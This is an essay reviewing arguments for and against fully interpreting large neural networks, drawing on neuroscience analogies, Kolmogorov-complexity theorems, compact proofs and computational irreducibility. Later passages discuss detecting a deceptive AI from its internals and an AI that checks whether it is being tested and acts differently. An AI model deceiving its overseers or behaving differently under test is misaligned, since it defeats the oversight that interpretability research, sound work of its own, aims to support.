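In his 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?", the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined colleagues studying a broken radio as they would a cell. They would buy many identical working radios, remove the components one at a time or shoot metal particles at them (as Jonas and Kording recount in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017), and note which damage caused which fault. They would name each part after the resulting fault and compile a long catalogue. They might still be unable to repair the broken radio, because a component can look normal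 and be in the right place but still be out of tune. An engineer can repair it using a circuit diagram that gives quantities as well as connections.

Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a precise, quantitative language of that kind. He was not arguing that cells have no parts, and his own example, a radio, is built from parts. His point still applies to interpretability. A list of attention heads with names like "copies the name" may be no better than his catalogue if it leaves out how strongly each head acts and under what conditions.

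The roundworm *C. elegans* seems to be a harder case. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The difficulty of understanding even this small nervous system can be used to argue that understanding a network with billions of weights is hopeless. However, the map leaves out much of what a neuron does. Jonas and Kording point out that a wiring diagram does not give the chemical type of each connection or the rule by which each neuron turns inputs into outputs, and that some signalling chemicals also spread outside the connections. A neural network's weights include the sign and strength of every connection, and the rule for each neuron is a line of code. The worm is therefore good evidence that a map of connections is not an explanation, but weaker evidence about systems where the connection strengths and neuron rules are also known.

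Biologists have also gained control over some complex systems by finding one mechanism. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces, creating a fused gene that produces an enzyme that keeps blood cells dividing. The drug imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks this enzyme. It turned a disease that used to kill most patients within years into one that most can live with. Researchers didn't have to explain the whole cell first, with its thousands of kinds of interacting proteins. Most cancers have no single cause of this sort, so the example is a favourable one, but it shows that one part can determine an important outcome even in a system with countless interactions.

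Weather forecasting has improved enormously since the 1940s, but attempts to control the weather have been much less successful, and nobody can steer a hurricane. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes how an American team dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice into a hurricane in 1947, hoping to break it up at sea. The hurricane turned by 130 degrees and struck Georgia.

The essay asks whether brains will prove as hard to control, and several of the researchers who replied thought they would not. One reason they gave is that bodies and brains regulate themselves, so repairing a broken regulating mechanism might let the rest of the system largely restore itself. Trained networks have no comparable tendency to return to health, so this argument does not apply to them. Another researcher made a point that applies better to networks, which is that changing the constants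 in Lorenz's equations has far more effect than nudging X, Y or Z. Replacing 28 with 10, for example, makes the fluid settle into steady circulation instead of moving chaotically. A neural network's constants are its weights, and its developers can change all of them at any time, but they usually do not know which ones to change.

### A test on a chip that people understand

Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would work on a system whose workings are already known. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari game console of the late 1970s used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. The reconstruction is accurate enough for a simulation of it to run old video games.

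Engineers explain such a chip in levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries out an operation such as adding two numbers, and stores the result. The adder consists of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how much of this the methods would recover. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only how each one started up.

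Jonas and Kording began with the equivalent of brain lesions, disabling transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still started. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. The other 385 each stopped some games but not others, and some stopped only one. A careless researcher might conclude that a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was responsible for that game. Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

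The other methods did little better. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, though physically there is only one. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined more closely have no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation. A test of whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another found some real influences, but in the game Pitfall it missed the obvious influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers. Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some of these correctly matched the chip's clock and the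 signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the matches revealed very little about how the chip computes.

For critics of mechanistic interpretability, the most useful result is that the methods failed on the chip even with complete data and unlimited experiments. But the chip has as clear a hierarchy of parts as anything people have made, so the same failure on a language model would not show that the model can't be divided into parts.

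Two of the measurements could have made the chip look like a complex system of the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, although their joint activity was far from independent. The strength of the rhythms also fell off with frequency roughly as a power law, a pattern that many scientists read as a sign of a system balanced between order and disorder. Someone with only these statistics might have guessed that the chip's behaviour emerged from countless weak influences, but the chip is a small, predictable machine made of switches. The signs of chaos that researchers report in language models deserve the same caution.

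Some of the failure was specific to this experiment. The games were programs in memory, so they were unlikely to be found in the transistors, whereas a network stores what it has learned in its weights. Jonas and Kording also thought the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as the same sum. Researchers who study language models can come closer to that, for example by using pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated. But Jonas and Kording could check each finding against the chip's known design, and nobody has such a design for a large language model.

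### Grown systems that are open to inspection

Interpretability researchers compare neural networks to living things as often as their critics do. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to start the field, has written that machine learning has the elegance of biology rather than that of mathematics or physics. He meant that a simple training process produces intricate structures, as evolution does. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei quotes Olah as saying that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Developers set the conditions, as a gardener does for a plant, but cannot predict what structure will form. Anthropic's 2025 study "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses the same comparison in its title.

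Olah treats the resemblance between neural networks and living things as a reason to look inside networks, as anatomists looked inside bodies. But the resemblance cannot show that researchers will find anything like organs there. Simon gave an evolutionary reason to expect organisms to have separable parts, but it applies only weakly to the training of neural networks.

Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, instead emphasises how neural networks differ from living things. In August 2025, replying to the claim that interpretability is unachievable, he wrote that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He argued that they should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists do not seem discouraged by the harder task.

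Each part of that description needs a qualification. As Olah's saying implies, people did not design what the network learned. A model is closed in a laboratory, but much less so when it works as an agent that reads websites and runs programs. It is deterministic only if the computer does its arithmetic in the same order each time. In the smallest model that Jones tested, changing how the computer grouped its requests changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Researchers can fix the order, so this is more an inconvenience than an objection.

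Potts could have added that researchers can read every number in a network and repeat an experiment on it exactly. This gives them a huge advantage over neuroscientists, who cannot return a mouse to exactly the state it was in a minute ago. Arguments from how little neuroscientists understand about the brain are much weaker when applied to networks, because neuroscientists have struggled partly from being unable to see or control most of what they study.

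But perfect access does not make a network any smaller. Jonas and Kording had perfect access to 3,510 transistors. The largest models in Jones's study have some 72 billion weights, about twenty million times as many, and a person reading one per second would need almost 2,300 years to finish. Computers can read the weights, but it is harder to find a description that is both correct and short enough to understand, and perfect access helps mainly with checking it. Jonas and Kording made the same point about the brain. If it is simple, they argued, someone can guess how it works and confirm the guess by experiment, but if it is not, guessing and testing may never produce an answer.

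Potts allows that current methods may not deliver the insights the field needs, and he takes the objection as a call to find better methods. He recommends that AI researchers be as ambitious as biologists, which is a more modest aim than it sounds. Biologists are undaunted partly because they don't wait for a complete account of an organism, and imatinib was developed without one. Their example gives AI researchers reason to hope for many correct explanations of particular mechanisms, but much less reason to expect a full explanation of any large model.

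## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

Several researchers have tried to settle by mathematical proof whether anyone could fully explain a large model, a question that comparisons with organisms and the weather leave open. They treat an explanation as a message and ask how short it can be while still matching what the model does.

### From terabytes to a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the argument informally. Explaining a model in a paragraph would mean compressing terabytes of weights into less than a kilobyte. If such a billionfold reduction were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller and more efficient, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. Hinton similarly remarked that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, the problem would have been solved long ago.

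This argument applies only to explanations complete enough to replace the model, and many useful explanations are not. "It finds the name that occurs twice and copies the other one" tells a reader what GPT-2 Small will do with the sentence about Mary and John, but nobody could rebuild GPT-2 Small from it.

Hinton's remark has another gap, because a short rule can exist without anyone finding it. The digits of pi look random, and someone who had only the digits might study them for years without discovering the short program that prints them. Training might find short rules that programmers had missed.

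File size is also a poor guide to how much there is to explain. Before training, a model's weights are typically random numbers that a short program generates from a single starting value. That program can reproduce the file exactly, even though the file is as large as it will be after training.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string, is a better measure than file size. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but one line of code prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter.

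Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program in one language can start with a translator for another. A more serious drawback is that no method can calculate it for every string. Finding a program that produces a string shows that the string's complexity is at most that program's length, but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists. So nobody can measure the Kolmogorov complexity of a language model, and the size of its compressed weights gives only an upper limit.

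### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang's 2026 theorem relates the length of an explanation to how well the AI performs. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, since people can read and remember only so much, and do not try to define interpretability further. Someone reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits a year, while a model with a billion weights usually takes up 16 billion bits. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

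Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI gives to output y when the input is x. The measure of performance is −log₂ Q(y|x), the logarithm of what the field calls perplexity. It is 0 if the AI was certain of the right output, 1 if it gave it a probability of one half, and about 10 if it gave it one in a thousand. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that turns x into y, and let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to x. Then, on average over inputs and their correct outputs,

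−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output. If the right outputs are complex and the AI predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

The proof uses the explanation to build a program. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed interpreting program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. These probabilities define a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The code divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with lengths equal to the probabilities. The codeword for y has just enough binary digits to identify an interval inside y's segment, and −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 digits always suffice. A decoder, the explanation and the codeword together form a program that turns x into y, so their combined length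 is at least C(y|x), the length of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term in the bound accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

For example, suppose that the shortest program for getting from a question to its correct answer is 5,000 bits long, and that the AI gives this answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The codeword then supplies about 1,000 bits and the logarithmic term covers another 24, so the explanation needs at least 3,976 bits, leaving the constant aside. At seven bits per character, that is 568 characters, or about a hundred words, so in this case the theorem permits an explanation the length of a paragraph.

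### How large the bound can get

For a single question, the bound can never be much larger than the answer, which is why a requirement of a hundred words may seem weak. A program can produce any answer by printing it word for word, so C(y|x) cannot much exceed the answer's length. An answer of a thousand English words takes up about 39,000 bits, or five kilobytes, so the theorem cannot require an explanation much longer than that.

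The constant weakens the bound further, because it allows for the length of the program that interprets the explanation. "The model names the capital of the country in question" is a short explanation only for a reader who already knows the capitals. A program that could turn such sentences into exact probabilities would need to contain much of what an educated person knows. It could easily be longer than any single answer, in which case the inequality would hold however short the explanation was.

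The bound is much larger if the same proof covers many questions. For example, an AI might memorise a telephone directory with a million random ten-digit numbers. Each number contains about 33 bits, so an explanation of how the AI answers one query may be tiny. But an explanation of the whole AI, together with a list of the names, would be enough to reproduce every number. The explanation must therefore contain about 33 million bits, or four megabytes, and the constant matters much less at that size.

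The theorem is strongest when a model has memorised arbitrary details. If the right response to a request is a fresh series of 1,000 coin flips, the answer is complex, but even the best possible AI can give it a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The two sides of the inequality then roughly balance, and the explanation can be very short. If the right response is always the same random 1,000-bit password, an AI that has learned it gives it a probability near 1, and a faithful explanation has to contain the password. Suzuki and Wang use an example like the password one to show that their bound can be much larger than one based on how unpredictable the outputs are.

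The theorem therefore supports the claim that a model may contain too much information for a short and complete summary. It gives little support to the idea that networks are hard to explain because their parts interact in complicated ways, since it applies just as well to a directory.

Nobody knows how large the right-hand side is for real language, and Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can calculate it in practice. They conjecture that it is large, because no program generated good text before large language models, and they expect experience to confirm this. Their argument is the same as Hinton's and has the same weakness, although decades of failed attempts are some evidence for the conjecture.

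### The Complexity Gap Theorem

A simpler result covers deterministic models. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Shrisha Rao proves what he calls the Complexity Gap Theorem. If the shortest program for a model f has K(f) bits, any explanation g whose shortest program is shorter by more than a fixed constant must differ from f on at least one input. Otherwise, a program for g would also be a program for f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest one. The shortest program for a perfect explanation therefore has exactly K(f) bits.

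The theorem is correct, but it does little more than restate the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. It also does not establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or which ones, so the only error might be on a meaningless string that nobody will ever type.

Rao also considers how the length of an explanation grows with the number of inputs to a model. If the output changes by at most L when the inputs move a distance of 1, and an error of δ is acceptable, one can divide the input space into small cells and record one output for each. This takes roughly (L/δ)^d cells for d inputs. When L/δ is 10, two inputs need about a hundred cells and ten inputs need about ten billion. A table of values is therefore a poor explanation of a model with many inputs, but a trained network may not need one, since a function of ten inputs may also have a one-line formula.

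### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, defends a much stronger conclusion. Rao's theorem describes a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, whereas Cheng holds that what is valuable in a language model and what cannot be explained are "the same part". The argument is a proof by contradiction:

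1. Assume that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. Then a set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

Expert systems were the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into if-then rules. The systems worked in some narrow fields but failed as a route to general AI.

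The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. In step 3, "expert system" means any possible set of readable rules, including rules that nobody has written yet. Step 4 relies on the record of systems that people wrote by hand from what experts could tell them. That record shows that interviewing experts did not produce rules as good as a language model. It does not show how well the rules that researchers might extract from a trained network, perhaps millions of them, would perform.

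The arithmetic that a computer carries out to run a language model is itself a set of rules that describes the model completely. A person can read each step, such as "multiply these two numbers and add the result to that one". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of these steps for a given input the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the model gives the resulting output. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. If Cheng means to exclude such rules because nobody could take in so many steps, the argument is again about length, and the history of expert systems doesn't strengthen it.

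The conclusion also goes further than the proof. Even if no set of rules covers everything a model does, some of its valuable abilities could still be easy to explain, and some of what remains unexplained could be worthless.

Cheng's second argument does not depend on history. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Cheng thinks the obstacle is the structure of what they know, while the usual interpretation is that there are too many details to list. In an ancient Chinese story, a cook named Ding carves an ox perfectly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment before. According to Cheng, no list of separate rules can capture quantities that continuously determine one another.

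But mathematicians often write down such relationships, as Lorenz did in his three equations for a heated fluid. Cheng counts formulas among the "discrete" tools that can only approximate a continuous process. A language model, however, runs on a digital computer, where every weight and activation has a finite number of digits, so the process being described is not continuous. Cheng also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a language model could not explain itself. That theorem concerns which statements about arithmetic a formal system can prove. It does not prevent a system from containing a full description of itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own code.

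Cheng does not oppose interpretability research. He recommends that it aim to reduce the most dangerous blind spots and to build causal understanding of particular mechanisms.

### Explanations that are partial, piecemeal or long

Rao's theorem and Suzuki and Wang's rule out only explanations that are both short and perfect. One reply is to give up perfection deliberately. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* treats explaining a model as sending a message that describes its behaviour, and divides the length of the message into two parts:

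length of the description = length of the explanation + length of the corrections.

A simpler explanation needs more corrections. Because researchers have the model itself, they can decide how much error to accept and then look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

How much this saves depends on the model. Suppose a model answers yes or no to each of 1,048,576 possible inputs and follows a one-line rule except in 1,000 cases scattered at random. Listing the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, but the rule alone is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the exceptions made up half of all cases, the rule would be useless. The theorems do not establish which of these cases a language model resembles, and Suzuki and Wang leave almost faithful explanations to future work.

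Hendrycks and Hiscott would reply that the 1,000 exceptions are what safety researchers need to know about. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. This is a fair objection to relying on the rule alone, but someone with both the rule and the model can run them side by side and treat every disagreement as a warning. This catches exceptions as they occur, though it cannot list them in advance.

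Another reply is that nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind. The imaginary telephone directory has ten million digits, more than a hundred times the record for reciting pi from memory, yet anyone can look up a number in it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, aim for an explanation of this kind. They split the 67 million weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, using training to find a split in which only a small fraction of the pieces matters for any one input. A person studying a particular answer could then ignore the rest. This would work less well for showing that a model will never do something, because that requires checking every piece and every way the pieces combine.

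Rao supports such local explanations by proving that if a model's output changes slowly, a single number describes it well enough near any given input. This does not help much, since "the output is about 0.7 around here" hardly explains anything. Rao also claims that explanations stay very short over larger neighbourhoods, but his proof does not count the space needed to store a separate value for each small region within them.

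An explanation could also be much longer than a paragraph and still be far shorter than a terabyte of weights. A book of 100,000 words takes up about half a megabyte, so an explanation a million times shorter than the weights would fill about two books. Hendrycks and Hiscott's limit of a kilobyte describes what one person can keep in mind at once, and engineers don't apply it to other machines. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but a team with good documents can understand one well enough to maintain it and investigate its crashes. No one knows whether a two-book explanation of a large language model exists. Finding it would be a further problem, since even searching for a single circuit can take an enormous amount of computation.

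### Proofs as a test of explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) measures the trade-off between an explanation's length and its accuracy on real but tiny networks. The paper uses an understanding of how a network works to prove a minimum share of answers that it gets right. An explanation that leaves something out can still support a valid proof, but the guarantee is weaker because the proof must assume the worst about everything unexplained.

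They trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and about 8,300 weights. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

Gross and colleagues first worked out how one network finds the largest of four numbers, then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much as 40. Numbers that are close together are harder to separate. If the four numbers are 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53 per cent of the attention. The copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in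 roughly one case in 8,000.

They then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof and compared them. The length of a proof is hard to define, so they used the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. These are three of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations to check it | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
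| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network. It runs the network on all 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. The second uses the facts that the order of the numbers hardly matters and that attention can be checked separately from copying. It examines only inputs with at most three different numbers and derives a guarantee for the rest. This makes it about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another sixteen times shorter, but its guarantee is a further 25 points lower.

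Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. This is the best evidence so far that a mechanistic explanation can compress what a network does, and that researchers can measure the compression. But the networks did one simple task, and even there the shortest proofs lost much of the accuracy.

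The losses came mainly from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small contributions from the weights that fit no part of the explanation. These contributions largely cancel in practice and do little harm, but a proof cannot assume that they cancel unless someone can explain why. It has to allow for the possibility that they all push the answer in the wrong direction. These worst cases compound as one component feeds into the next, until the guarantee is worthless. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed less than one correct answer in 100,000. The complex-systems objection is strong here, because many weak influences can leave a network's behaviour almost unchanged and still make it very hard to give a short proof of what the network will do.

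### What the length of an explanation should measure

This experiment also raises a doubt about the terabyte argument, because whether a proof counts as compression depends on what it is compared with. Each network has about 8,300 weights, but running it on every input takes 140 trillion operations. The second proof takes 34 million operations, which is about four thousand times the number of weights but about four million times fewer operations than the full computation.

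Interpretability researchers have argued online about which comparison is right. Some think the length of a complete description shouldn't be the concern, because a person can understand a car by learning how a combustion engine works, without knowing the position of every plate and cable. Others reply that length matters but critics measure the wrong length. They think an explanation should compress the record of every step the network takes on all its training data, and that the weights are only the program that produces this record.

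Defenders of the second view imagine showing a car to a seventeenth-century scholar who accepts that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal and that petrol burns and expands. A complete frame-by-frame record of the car's movements would eventually convince him that it can drive, and his remaining difficulty would be holding the whole record in his head. People already understand the basic steps of a neural network, which are additions and multiplications, but they lack a shorter way to see why billions of these steps lead to a particular answer.

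A model with a billion weights performs roughly two billion operations for each word it reads, so running it over a trillion words takes about two trillion operations per weight. An explanation could be longer than the weights and still be a billion times shorter than a record of these operations. Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison between a terabyte and a kilobyte would then be irrelevant, but the task would be no easier, because there is much more to compress.

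The view that the computation is what needs compressing seems closer to what people mean by understanding. Programmers sometimes compete to write a program in as few characters as possible, and the winning entries are hard to follow. Adding clear names and comments makes a program longer but easier to understand. Kolmogorov complexity also measures only a program's length, leaving out how long it takes to run and how hard it is to follow. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge part of this problem. They note that language models reuse the same weights many times, so their computation is even larger than their number of weights, and suggest that future theorems take running time into account.

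Researchers who look for the best way to divide up a network face the same choice. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) starts from the principle that the shortest description is best. It notes that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but longer than necessary, and that its parts have mixed meanings. Bushnaq and colleagues, who build on that work, regard the length of a description of the parameters as only a stand-in for the length of a description of the computation the network performs with them. No theorem yet gives a lower limit on the length of an explanation of that computation.

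## Limits on finding the parts and on predicting without running the network

Even if a large network has a short and faithful explanation, researchers need time to find it, and more time to work out what it implies for a new case. Some critics think this time is the main obstacle. They argue that nobody can predict what an advanced AI will do faster than by running it, or that finding its working parts would take an impossible amount of computation.

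### Processes without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, illustrated it with cellular automata. A simple one is a row of black and white cells that all change colour at once by a fixed rule. Under his Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. This process has a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start, so looking up two cells replaces about a million updates.

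Rule 30 is only slightly different. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The colours of the middle cell show no obvious pattern, and Wolfram conjectured that no method finds its colour at a distant step much faster than working through the steps. He based this on failed attempts to find a shortcut, not on a proof, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling one version of the question.

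But some facts about rule 30 are easy to predict. After n steps, the pattern is 2n + 1 cells wide, its outermost cells are black, and the middle cell has been black about half the time.

Wolfram applied the idea to machine learning in an essay of August 2024. He trained very simple networks, some of them built from cellular-automaton rules, and they learned their tasks in ways that followed no plan he could recognise. He concluded that training picks out complicated computations that happen to do the job. If so, there will often be no simpler reason why a network works. His examples show that this can happen, but not that it always does. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers, and all of them used the same method, which people could describe.

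### Predicting an AI in its environment

Peter Park used irreducibility to argue against interpretability in his 2022 post *The limited upside of interpretability*. He drew on Beckage and colleagues, who contrast the solar system with an ecosystem. Astronomers can calculate the earth's future position with a simple model that bypasses the stages in between. Beckage and colleagues argue that ecosystems often allow no such model, because nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, and because species interact in complicated ways and create new ways of living. Park expects the same to be true of a highly capable AI and its surroundings.

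He concludes that the most efficient way to predict such an AI is to run it in the exact environment where it will work, and that data from inside the network offer no shortcut. If the environment is unknown, researchers have to rely on simple models based on sound principles, which can predict only a few things. One of the rare precise successes he mentions is Fisher's principle in evolutionary biology, which correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females but predicts almost no other traits.

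Park is especially doubtful that researchers could detect deception from a network's internals. He compares an AI's deceptive intent to animals' sex drive. Biologists learned from behaviour that evolution gave animals a drive for sex, and that this drive no longer reliably produces offspring when contraception is available. They still know little about which genes produce it. Park also cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to model the brain that fell far short of its goal. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, replied that mismanagement and hype could explain that failure, and that scientists understood the brain far better than they had twenty years earlier.

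Irreducibility does not prevent explanation. In a passage Park quotes, Beckage and colleagues observe that ecologists can often explain in hindsight how a chain of interactions led to an outcome they could not have predicted. Much interpretability research also aims to explain outcomes in hindsight, for example when researchers ask why a model gave a wrong answer.

Coarse predictions are also possible. Beckage and colleagues point out that ecologists may predict roughly which species will make up a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. Erik, another commenter, gave the example of AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human player. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it chose them could predict that it would win. Researchers might similarly find a mechanism by which an AI checks whether it is in a test, and see how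 the AI behaves when they change the result of that check. Erik called this unrealistically optimistic, but he saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out.

Erik also raised a problem with running the model to see what it does. Researchers can't easily tell whether a model is deceptive without giving it a chance to carry out the deception. A test in one environment also may not reveal what the model would do in an unknown one.

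Park accepted part of this. He agreed with a commenter named Beth that people's goals and habits are enough to predict a great deal about them. He still doubted whether researchers could find an AI's goals in its internal data and trust the result in an unfamiliar environment, where nothing guarantees that their assumptions still hold. Another reader objected that Park was switching between predictions that are likely to hold and predictions that are guaranteed to hold. No science outside fundamental physics offers that guarantee. Coarse models extrapolate well in chemistry and badly in ecology, and the reader thought it was too early to tell which of the two interpretability would resemble. The reader also complained that the word "irreducible" turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. That seems right, because a shortcut that works only some of the time would still be valuable.

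### Effects on the outside world

Remmelt Ellen praised Park's post but thought that irreducibility understated the problem. He argued that a computer can run an irreducible program but cannot faithfully simulate an ecosystem, because ecosystems are chaotic.

Ellen's own argument is about feedback. A model's outputs change the world that supplies its next inputs, so those inputs may be unlike anything in its training. Over longer periods, the surroundings also affect which AI components keep running and multiply. He expects this process to favour components whose side effects help them persist, even if nobody intended it. A component contains no record of why it survived, so inspecting it would not reveal the danger.

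Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this reasoning applies to essentially any computer program with inputs and outputs. He counted at least six of Ellen's fourteen obstacles, including irreducibility, that apply equally to every program. People understand some programs well enough for that understanding to be useful, so these obstacles do not rule out understanding a neural network. Another reader compared Ellen's argument to dismissing antibiotics because many infections are not bacterial.

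Ellen argues that networks are harder to understand than ordinary software because their parts can interact in many more ways, nobody wrote them in a familiar programming language, and their inputs are less standardised. These differences are real, but they are a matter of degree. An email program also operates among millions of unpredictable people, yet an engineer can establish that it encrypts passwords before sending them.

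Ellen is right that such a check leaves out most of what happens next. Someone who knew exactly why a model recommends a company's shares would still need to study the market to predict what happens to the price when a million people follow its advice. Nanda's reply does not depend on complete explanations either. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many, though he had earlier hoped it would fully reverse-engineer models.

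### One pass and many

How much irreducibility matters depends on what one wants to predict. Most current language models are transformers, which choose each word in one pass through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. Running one pass usually takes a fraction of a second, so predicting its result in some other way gains little. The number of layers also limits how long an irreducible process one pass can carry out. A network with a hundred layers cannot work through a million steps of rule 30 one after another, so if it reliably gives the right colour, it must be using a shortcut or a memorised answer.

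The argument is stronger for long texts and for agents. A model that produces at most one word per pass needs at least 10,000 passes to write 10,000 words, and each word becomes part of the input to later passes. An agent also receives web pages, error messages and replies from people, many of which nobody could have known in advance.

However, some questions about a program are hard to answer even if it always finishes quickly. Brainwagon's *Why Understanding Programs is Hard* describes a tiny program by the computer scientist Ed Felten. It scrambles whatever the user types, keeps nine bytes of the result, scrambles those, and prints "Drat" if the new result begins with "abcdefghij". Anyone can read every step, but there is no practical way to tell whether any input makes it print "Drat". Nine bytes can take 2⁷² values, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 150,000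 years to try them all.

A rough answer is much easier to get. If the scrambling behaves like a random process, each value has one chance in 2⁸⁰ of producing the ten letters, so the odds are about 255 to 1 that no input works. Someone who wants to be certain that a network will never do something harmful could face the same difficulty, even if they understand every step well.

### Why searching for circuits can be hard

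A network of 100 neurons contains 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of neurons. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, and each additional neuron doubles the time. A better method might avoid most of the tests, as people can find a name in an alphabetical list without reading all of it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated which kinds of circuit a fast method can find.

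They studied networks made only of layers of neurons, without attention heads. Their basic problem is to find, for a given network, input and number u, a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output on that input as the whole network when all the other neurons are switched off. They call such a set a sufficient circuit.

Computer scientists consider a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the power is two, doubling the size roughly quadruples the number of steps. The class NP includes problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, and the hardness results imply intractability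 only if that conjecture is true.

Finding a small sufficient circuit is NP-hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove this in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* by converting a problem already known to be hard, deciding whether a crowd contains k people who all know each other, into a search for a circuit. Their network has one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two for the input and output. A crowd of five people with six such pairs gives a network of 13 neurons.

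Suppose k is 3. The output then depends on three acquaintance neurons, each of which depends on the neurons of both people involved. If three people all know each other, a circuit of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons is enough. If no three people do, any three acquaintance neurons involve at least four people, and the circuit needs at least nine neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also quickly find groups of people who all know each other.

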